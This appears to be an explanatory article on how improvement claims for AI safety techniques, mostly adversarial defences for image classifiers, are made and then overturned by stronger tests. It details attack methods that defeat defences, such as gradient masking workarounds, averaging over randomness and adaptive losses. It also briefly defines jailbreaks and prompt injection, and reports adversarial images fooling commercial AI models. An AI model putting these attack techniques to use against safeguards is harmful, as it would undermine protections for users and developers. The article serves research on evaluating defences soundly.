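# How claims that one AI safety technique improves on another are established and overturned

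## What does it mean to say that one safety technique improves on another?

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems harder to misuse, more reliable or easier to inspect. They include training a model to withstand attacks, filtering what it reads and writes, removing dangerous knowledge from it, and interpreting its internal computations. Researchers usually introduce a new technique by comparing it with an older or simpler one, called the baseline. An improvement claim is the statement that technique B does better than technique A on a stated measure under stated conditions. Later tests often contradict such claims. This has been well documented for defences for image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into classes.

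Small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. A common protection is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on pictures that an attack has altered. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presented an influential version of it, and *Adversarial Interpolation Training* (Zhang and Xu, 2020) proposed a newer method. Both groups used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Zhang and Xu reported that their classifier labelled 68.7% of images correctly under attack, against 47.04% for the classifier of Mądry and colleagues. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then ran the same set of attacks on both classifiers, and Zhang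 and Xu's scored 36.45%, more than 7 points below the older one's 44.04%.

### The parts of an improvement claim

Researchers test the claim by comparing two trained networks, which may differ in more than the technique. Zhang and Xu's network has 28 layers and the older one has 34. This difference in depth probably explains little of the result, because Carmon and colleagues used the same 28-layer design in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and their network was still 59.53% accurate under Croce and Hein's attacks.

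The conditions of the claim start with a threat model, a description of the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For classifiers the goal and the capability fit into one definition. Take an image x with the correct label y, and let f be the classifier. An adversarial example is a changed image x′ for which

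‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the size of a change is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and ε is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

A robustness figure also depends on what the attacker knows, and it means little unless that is stated. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights and computations, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Mądry and colleagues tested their network on images altered by a seven-step attack. The network's accuracy was 50.0% when the alterations were computed on the network itself, 64.2% when they were computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they were computed on a copy without adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence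 works, since developers cannot expect to keep a method secret.

They also argue that a claim without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Critics must also keep to the threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes may reveal something useful about the defence, but it does not refute the claim.

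The measure in this example is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change them within the allowed limit. Its exact value depends on the worst permitted change to every image, which is usually too expensive to compute. Researchers instead run particular attacks and count the images that survive. An attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured figure U is an upper bound on the true figure R:

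R_A ≤ U_A and R_B ≤ U_B.

Given these inequalities, U_B > U_A does not imply R_B > R_A, because the newer technique may have the looser bound. Zhang and Xu's reported figure was at least 32.25 points too high and the older classifier's was at least 3.00 points too high, and the difference was enough to reverse their order.

The reversed order also rests on upper bounds. It holds only if 44.04% is close to the older classifier's true figure, and there is good evidence that it is. In April 2026, 44.04% was still the lowest known figure for that classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifier defences, even though anyone had been able to try to lower it for years.

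The test is the procedure that produces the measured figure. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks with fixed settings, and counted a defence as failing on an image if any of the four succeeded. AutoAttack is a static attack set, meaning a fixed collection that testers reuse unchanged against every defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. A static set can seriously undermine a claim about a defence if it succeeds, but its failure proves much less, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

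Researchers also have to decide how much effort to spend on each technique, including training time, tuning and the work of attacking it. The effort spent on attacks is easy to overlook. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so these attacks may work poorly on a new one. An evaluation with standard attacks can therefore favour the new defence even when both techniques receive identical treatment.

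Finally, a defence can carry a cost to ordinary performance. The network design that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. On this count Zhang and Xu's classifier keeps its advantage, with 90.25% against 87.14% for the older one in Croce and Hein's tests. Which classifier is preferable then depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a fraction q of inputs comes from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack. Overall accuracy is then

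(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

On these figures, the older classifier has the highest overall accuracy once q exceeds about 29%. Below about 11%, a classifier with no defence is the most accurate, because the undefended network on RobustBench scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. Zhang and Xu's classifier is the most accurate between those two rates. That would support a claim about overall accuracy at moderate rates of attack, but not the claim about robust accuracy.

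Claims about language models have the same parts but use different measures. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection places instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, so a lower rate is better for the defence. The judge may be a rule, a classifier or another language model, and its errors affect the reported rate. Research on interpreting a model's internal computations often involves no attacker, but claims in that field still need a baseline, a test and a measure.

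### How papers usually make the claim

Zhang and Wang (2019) make the usual kind of improvement claim in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*. Their method alters a whole batch of training images together, without using the correct labels, to push the network's internal features for the batch away from those for the original images. The main evidence is a results table with one row per technique and one column per attack. The size of the improvement depends on the attack. Under a 20-step attack, their network kept 70.5% accuracy, against 44.9% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, a lead of 25.6 points. Under the strongest attack in the table, the figures were 60.6% and 45.4%, a lead of 15.2 points.

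Researchers can copy a baseline's figures from an earlier paper or run the baseline themselves. Zhang and Wang trained the Mądry baseline themselves and got 44.9%, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a 20-step attack. Results were similar in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *cifar10 challenge*, a public contest to attack a network from the same group. A 20-step attack left that network with 47.04% accuracy, the baseline figure that Croce and Hein later cited, and the same attack with ten random restarts left it with 45.21%. The baseline was therefore fairly stable, and a weak rerun does not explain the large lead.

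The row for another baseline, Bilateral Adversarial Training, lacks figures for four of the nine attacks, which suggests that Zhang and Wang copied it from their own earlier paper on the method. Copying published figures avoids the suspicion that authors trained a rival's method badly, but the figures come from a different test. Rerunning the baseline subjects both techniques to the same test, but the people tuning the baseline hope to beat it. Zhang and Wang trained the Mądry baseline for 100 passes over the data and their own method for 200. They explained that the baseline had stopped improving before 100 passes, whereas their method benefited from the longer schedule. That is reasonable, but readers have to take their word for when the baseline stopped improving.

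Papers then add ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and hold the rest fixed, to show where the gain comes from. Zhang and Wang replaced feature scattering, their way of altering the training images, with random changes and then with changes guided by the correct labels. Under the strongest attack, these versions had accuracies of 26.2% and 50.3%, against 60.6% for the full method. Zhang and Wang concluded that feature scattering was the main source of the added robustness. The ablation used the same attacks as the main table, so it could show which component raised the score but not whether the score was too high. Croce and Hein later brought the 60.6% down to 36.64%.

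Retests of this kind are much easier when authors release their trained models. Zhang and Xu released theirs on the page *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*, so others could test the network itself instead of a reconstruction. Croce and Hein could not obtain every model they asked for. A claim may go uncorrected because nobody outside can run the test, and the lack of a refutation is then weak evidence for the claim.

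### A lower score and a changed order

Finding that B is weaker than reported is different from finding that B is no better than A, and Croce and Hein's results include examples of both. The comparison below also includes networks from Rice, Wong and Kolter's *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) and from Pang and colleagues' *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, except in the last column, which gives percentage points.

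| Technique | Reported | Under AutoAttack | Lead over Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.04 | – |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 59.53 | +15.49 |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 58 | 53.42 | +9.38 |
| Pang and colleagues | 55.0 | 43.48 | −0.56 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6 | 36.64 | −7.40 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 36.45 | −7.59 |

Every score in the table fell on retesting. Carmon and colleagues' model lost 2.97 points and the baseline lost 3.00, so its lead hardly changed. Rice, Wong and Kolter's model lost more than the baseline but still scored well above it. The retests therefore corrected the scores without overturning the claim to beat the baseline. The leads could still have sources other than the training method, since Carmon and colleagues used extra training data and Rice, Wong and Kolter used a network twice as wide.

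An improvement claim is overturned when later tests show B to be no better than A on the stated measure and under the stated conditions. Zhang and Xu's claim to higher robust accuracy meets that definition. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point from the random choice of images, which is far too small to explain a gap of 7.59 points. The gap of 0.56 points for Pang and colleagues is within that error, so the most we can conclude is that their method was no better. Their network was also much smaller than the baseline's, so a fair comparison of the training methods would need networks of equal size.

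A technique can still be useful after a claim about it is overturned. Zhang and Xu's classifier, for example, still resists far more attacks than an undefended one. Overturning the claim that a technique improves on A also leaves open how it compares with other techniques. Croce and Hein measured 36.64% for Zhang and Wang's network, compared with 29.35% and 26.93% for two networks trained with the Bilateral method. Their retest therefore did not overturn the claim that Zhang and Wang's technique beats Bilateral, although it did overturn the claim that it beats the technique of Mądry and colleagues.

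A retest can remove the evidence for a claim without showing that the general idea is wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) lowered the scores of thirteen published defences, most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. They found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They still declined to conclude that the underlying techniques had no merit, because another version might pass a stronger test.

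A claim is narrowed when B does better only under tighter conditions than originally claimed. The results for AutoAttack's four component attacks show how this might apply to Zhang and Xu. Their classifier did worse than the older one under two of the white-box attacks (37.54% against 44.28%, and 38.99% against 44.75%). It did better under the third white-box attack (71.40% against 44.75%) and under the black-box attack (66.88% against 53.10%). The better white-box result has no practical value, because a white-box attacker can choose whichever attack works. The black-box result could support a narrower claim about attackers who see only the model's output scores, but that claim would be weak on present evidence, because Croce and Hein ran the attack only once per image, with 5,000 queries. Against a different defence, doubling the queries and adding restarts cut the share of images that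 survived from 20.44% to 8.0%, though they measured the second figure on only 500 images.

A claim is restored when someone corrects a flawed test and B proves better after all. A critic's test may be flawed because it allows larger changes than the defence promised to withstand, runs the baseline under easier conditions, or uses a weaker attack than the original paper did. For example, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack was slightly weaker than the attack Qin and colleagues had used on their own defence. AutoAttack left the defence with 52.84% robust accuracy, while the earlier attack, which needed much more computation, had brought it down to 52.81%.

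## Why did defences for image classifiers look stronger than they were?

Many defences scored well because they kept attacks from finding adversarial examples that still existed. How a defence can do this depends on how the attack searches.

### How a gradient attack searches

A white-box attacker chooses a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises L. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for their tests, repeats one small update:

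xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel. The search usually begins at a random point within the permitted limit, ε. Proj moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. After a set number of steps, the attacker checks whether the label has changed.

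The search works only if the gradient indicates which pixel changes will increase the classifier's loss. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 can still move a pixel from 20 to 28, which changes its rounded value from 16 to 32. Researchers call this effect gradient masking. It raises measured robust accuracy without changing true robust accuracy.

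### Defensive distillation

An early example is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. A classifier computes a score Zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T).

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, developers train one network at a high temperature and use its probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. They then run the second network at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network. They attributed this to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰.

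That explanation was also a reason for suspicion, since smaller gradients make adversarial examples harder to find without necessarily removing them. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method, a simple single-step attack. This added little support, because that attack relies on the gradient too.

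In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed why the original attack had failed. Training divides the network's scores by T, so the network learns to produce scores about T times larger. With T = 100, the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. When the network then runs at T = 1, its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and their gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient, and made two other small changes to the attack. Its success rate at producing a wrong label chosen in advance rose from 0.45% to 96.4% on images of handwritten digits.

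Carlini and Wagner's modified attack succeeded on only 86% of images when they ran it on an ordinary network. They acknowledged that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), largely removed that objection by introducing three attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could now evade defensive distillation, and proposed a variant.

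### Ten methods of detection

Since labelling adversarial examples correctly had proved difficult, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know that a detector is present, one who knows the detection method but not the trained detector, and one who knows everything about the detector.

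Six of the ten defences did much worse than reported even when the attacker knew nothing about them. The original tests had used weak attacks. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which examines a classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. It caught 81% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, while rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

An attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts as natural. Against such attacks, five of the ten methods gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. One method had looked good partly because it was tested on a simple network that was easy to attack. Bhagoji and colleagues had reduced each digit image to 25 main components of variation, which made that network nearly three times as hard to attack. But an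 undefended convolutional network, the usual design for images, was more accurate and harder to attack than the simple network with the defence. Carlini and Wagner found that adding the reduction step to a convolutional network gave no benefit.

Another apparent success was due to the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the images' borders, where pixels in that dataset are almost always zero and typical attacks make them slightly positive. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

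The most resistant detector, by Feinman and colleagues, runs the network many times with different parts switched off at random and rejects an image if the outputs disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it failed, and the detector caught 60% of the images. They concluded that their loss was hard to optimise, replaced it with an average over several fixed random settings, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, their retest would have greatly overstated the defence's strength. Even so, attacks on CIFAR-10 needed changes about five times larger than before, though still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only method they had not completely broken.

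These results are somewhat uncertain because Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods, which had no public code. They found Metzen and colleagues' detector very difficult to train, but their version reproduced the original 99% on simple attacks, so a faulty reconstruction is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### Obfuscated gradients and how attackers get around them

By 2018 researchers routinely tested defences with many-step attacks, and defences that happened to disrupt those attacks began to look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attackers, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows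 from a defence's design. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

They distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients arise when a defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The remedy is to run the image through the real defence but use a smooth stand-in for the blocked step when computing the gradient. If g is the blocked step, f is the rest of the classifier, and g changes images only slightly, the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing:

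∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

An attacker can estimate gradients through a defence by replacing the part that isn't differentiable with a smooth stand-in. The estimate is only approximate, but it is usually good enough over many attack steps. For thermometer encoding, the stand-in was a smooth version of the encoding itself, and the defence's reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

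Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices. Each gradient then reflects one random draw, and the next draw may point elsewhere. The attacker can average over n draws r₁, …, rₙ at every step:

∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σₖ ∇f_rₖ(x).

Xie and colleagues proposed resizing and padding each image at random as a defence. The strongest attack they tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran such an attack by sampling from the random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

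Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, for example when a defence repeatedly adjusts an image to resemble its training data before classifying it. The gradient is a product with one factor for each step in the chain, so it can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. An attacker can get around this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the adjustment leaves unchanged, and searching over z. Attackers can also compute the gradient through a stand-in for the whole chain, which reduced the accuracy of one such defence, PixelDefend, from 46% to 9%. The same method succeeded only 45% of the time against another, Defense-GAN, so that defence was only partially defeated.

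The same paper lists five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.

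None of these signs should appear if the gradient attack is working properly. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the black-box sign. In its authors' tests, it kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% against images altered using a different network.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that the signs might not cover every case, but later papers treated their absence as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add, shows none of the five signs. They tested it on photographs from 100 classes, using an adversarially trained network without the noise as the baseline. Under ten-step PGD, the noisy network's accuracy was 70.26%, compared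 with 65.44% for the baseline, but it fell to 62.70% when they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws. This reversal occurred in all sixteen of their PGD comparisons, which covered two network designs, several versions of the noise and two limits on the size of the change to the image. Under a weaker, one-step attack, the noisy network stayed above the baseline in seven of sixteen comparisons even with averaging. A defence may therefore have a masked gradient even if it shows none of the signs, though showing one still makes a masked gradient probable.

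### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers responded by testing each defence with attacks designed for it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that had faced such adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose the thirteen defences they examined from papers accepted at three leading conferences, taking only one when several used the same idea, and reported every defence they selected, whatever the result. This makes the sample more informative than a collection of known failures, but it is not random, because they chose defences that were clear illustrations.

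Nearly all thirteen papers attempted an adaptive attack, because earlier failures had made such tests standard, though Tramèr and colleagues describe three as lacking a proper adaptive analysis. The usual weakness was that researchers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without reworking it for their own. Others ran too few steps, or combined so many goals in one loss that the search could not make progress on all of them.

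Tramèr and colleagues first read each defence's paper and code to find the parts it depended on. They then wrote the simplest loss that captured the attacker's aim, chose an optimisation method, and revised both whenever an attempt failed. A good loss rises only when the attack gets closer to success. One defence used a separate detector for each class, and its authors tested it with an attack that tried to satisfy all the wrong-class detectors at once. An attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the class that the network outputs, so this attack wasted much of the change it was allowed to make to the image. With a corrected loss, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

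Sometimes the original attack had not run for long enough. Pang and colleagues trained a group of networks to differ in how they ranked the wrong classes, so that one altered image would be less likely to mislead them all. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested with projected gradient descent, using ten steps that were each a tenth of that limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three runs per image. They then added a different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image and moves back towards the original, and repeated it until accuracy reached 0%.

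At a limit of 0.02, Pang and colleagues had originally reported 30.4% accuracy for their method and 27.8% for an adversarially trained network. This lead was surprising for a method that never trains on altered images, and it hinted at a problem. The retest cut the method's accuracy to 0% at a limit of 0.01, which also overturned the claim that it beat adversarial training.

The evaluation of ME-Net contained a subtler mistake. ME-Net deletes a random share of each image's pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. The original evaluation was thorough, and its white-box attack used a stand-in for the reconstruction, but the attack computed each gradient from a single random deletion. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the reported accuracy of about 35%, then averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, which reduced accuracy to 15%. They could not reduce it much further.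 The trained network still had about 10% accuracy when they attacked it without the deletion and reconstruction, which suggests that training on reconstructed images had given it a little real robustness.

A second version of ME-Net included adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% with the same network design, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. This is probably because adversarial training prepares a network only for the altered images that its training attack can find. If the added defence weakens that attack, the network trains on easy examples and remains vulnerable to harder ones.

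The same thing had happened with thermometer encoding. The accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30% on retesting, while adversarial training alone scored about 47%. The most extreme case was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and was meant to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy with adversarial training from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

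The teams behind twelve of the thirteen papers replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A similar case arose four years later, despite stronger advice on testing. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that turns each image into a stack of noisy copies at four resolutions. Separate classifiers then predict a label from different layers of the network, because an attack that changes the final label often leaves the labels predicted from earlier layers unchanged. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of that classifier's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. It then ranks the classes by a middling score, such as the median or the third highest,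 so that one very confident classifier cannot decide the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about 5 percentage points above the best existing method. Adding light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%. They measured all of these with AutoAttack. They observed that attacks on their network produced recognisable features of the target class, and proposed that a network with this property will usually be robust.

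In November 2024 Jie Zhang and three colleagues reported that an adaptive attack had cut the defence's accuracy to almost zero, but their test was flawed. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, and applied the limit of 8 to each round separately. The total change was about 16 after two rounds and could reach 160 after 20. Zhang's group acknowledged the error.

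They corrected the attack and joined forces with a second team that had been testing the same defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original evaluation could have found adversarial examples at all. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one in only 60% of cases. They then built a stronger attack in stages, and measured robust accuracy after each:

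| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images prepared on a copy that uses a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and the second team's | 10.9 | 13.6 |

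The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while preparing the images, which indicates that CrossMax had been masking the gradient. None of these attacks needed a new technique. The figures come from 100 images per collection, so each has a standard error of about 3 points at the low end. That is small compared with a fall of 34 points or more.

The correction raised the defence's score from near zero to between 11% and 14%, but did not restore the original claim. Part of that claim is still untested because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger networks or the versions with adversarial training. Fort measured over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger network and a properly limited attack, but called the figure preliminary. Unless the true figure is much higher, it is also far below the roughly 43% that the defence had supposedly surpassed.

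Fort also questioned whether robust accuracy was a fair measure. Some of the successful attacks seemed to change what people saw. A lecture audience agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. If such cases were common, robust accuracy would count many reasonable answers as failures. But the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of their own successful attacks made changes with no recognisable meaning. To show that the measure is unfair to this defence, researchers would need to count how often the attacks change people's answers.

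### Where image defences stand

Zhang and colleagues had hoped that the defence might add a new approach to the few that have held up, but they concluded after their retest that it did not. Adversarial training is the main approach among those few that has no mathematical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also argued that patiently applying known ideas is now usually enough to break a new defence, so authors could usually find the weakness before publishing.

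The problem has spread from small research classifiers to commercial products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used PGD on public CLIP models, which match pictures with text, to alter images. They showed these images to commercial AI models whose weights they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify people or accept prohibited images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Attacks known for about a decade therefore still worked on leading models in 2026, and Zhang and colleagues describe the robustness of AI vision as "still largely unsolved". The experiment did not test any particular defence, so it does not overturn any claim of improvement.

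## When does a better-tuned older method erase the improvement?

In the cases so far, a stronger attack lowered the new technique's score. A claim can also fail because the baseline was weaker than it had to be. Researchers may have trained it for too long, or chosen poor values for its hyperparameters, the settings that control training. Correcting these mistakes raises the baseline's score and can erase the newer technique's lead, even if nobody finds fault with the newer technique.

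### Plain adversarial training and TRADES

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues looks for network weights θ that solve

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

The inner part finds the permitted change δ that most increases the loss ℓ on each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, PGD does the inner search. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the aim in two:

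min_θ Σᵢ { CE(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θ(xᵢ + δ)) }.

CE (cross-entropy) penalises wrong labels on unaltered images. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the network's output probabilities move when the image changes. A larger β gives more weight to robustness and less to ordinary accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. The network that Mądry and colleagues released had a robust error of about 53% under a similar attack. Researchers generally saw the difference as a substantial improvement in the training method.

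Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) traced most of the improvement to when training stopped. They ran plain adversarial training and measured robust error on the test images after each pass over the data. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, dropped sharply after 100 passes, robust error briefly fell to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and saw it on four image collections, including ImageNet, where robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

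Networks without adversarial training rarely behave this way. Their test error usually keeps falling as training continues, so researchers had learned to train for as long as they could. Training that long hurts adversarial training, and it had weakened the baseline. The published TRADES figure came from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) taken soon after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, it lost its advantage too.

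| Robust error on CIFAR-10 (%) | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint, attack from the TRADES evaluation | 42.3 | 43.4 |
| Best checkpoint, attack by Rice and colleagues | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| End of training | 51.4 | 50.6 |

Rice and colleagues' main comparison was 43.2% against 43.4%, but those figures come from different implementations of the attack. With the same attack on both networks, plain adversarial training is ahead by 1.1 or 1.8 points. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the safest conclusion is that TRADES was no better. For this test, that overturns the claim that TRADES gave higher robust accuracy, although the TRADES network was about as robust as reported.

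This comparison is flawed because both groups chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on the test images. The lowest of many fluctuating error rates is partly luck, so the error on new images would tend to be higher. Proper early stopping uses a validation set, which is a group of images kept out of both training and the final test. To check how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used them to choose the checkpoint for a smaller network. Its robust error on the test images was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images themselves. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images therefore lowered the reported error by only 0.2 percentage points. It also favoured both methods in the main comparison, so it is unlikely to explain why TRADES lost its lead.

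Rice and colleagues argued that early stopping could match virtually all recent gains over plain adversarial training. On the smaller network, they also tried several common remedies for overfitting, and only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 40.2% robust error. Carmon and colleagues' network, which also used extra data, likewise kept a large lead under AutoAttack. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because robust error varied by about 4 points between the last few training passes, and choosing the best checkpoint on the test images may therefore have improved this figure more than the others.

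Less visible choices, such as how the learning rate was lowered, also mattered. Rice and colleagues compared several schedules, and none of the smoother ones matched the best result from a single abrupt drop. A paper that copied the baseline's objective but used a smoother schedule would have reported a weaker baseline.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, that TRADES can also produce misleadingly high scores. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. One network had 24.4% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, so choosing between the two by PGD score would have selected the worse network. A black-box attack also did much better than PGD on the second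 network, which is a sign of gradient masking.

The cause seems to be the second half of the TRADES objective, which rewards the network when the training attack fails to move its outputs. A network can achieve this by masking its gradients, which makes them useless to that attack. With batches of 256 images, Li and colleagues found masking in seven of ten runs at β = 3 and in none at β = 6. With batches of 128, they found it in all ten runs at β = 3 and in one at β = 6. Many TRADES networks are therefore unaffected. Masking would make TRADES look better under PGD, the attack that Rice and colleagues used, so it gives no reason to doubt their result.

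### PPO and direct preference optimisation

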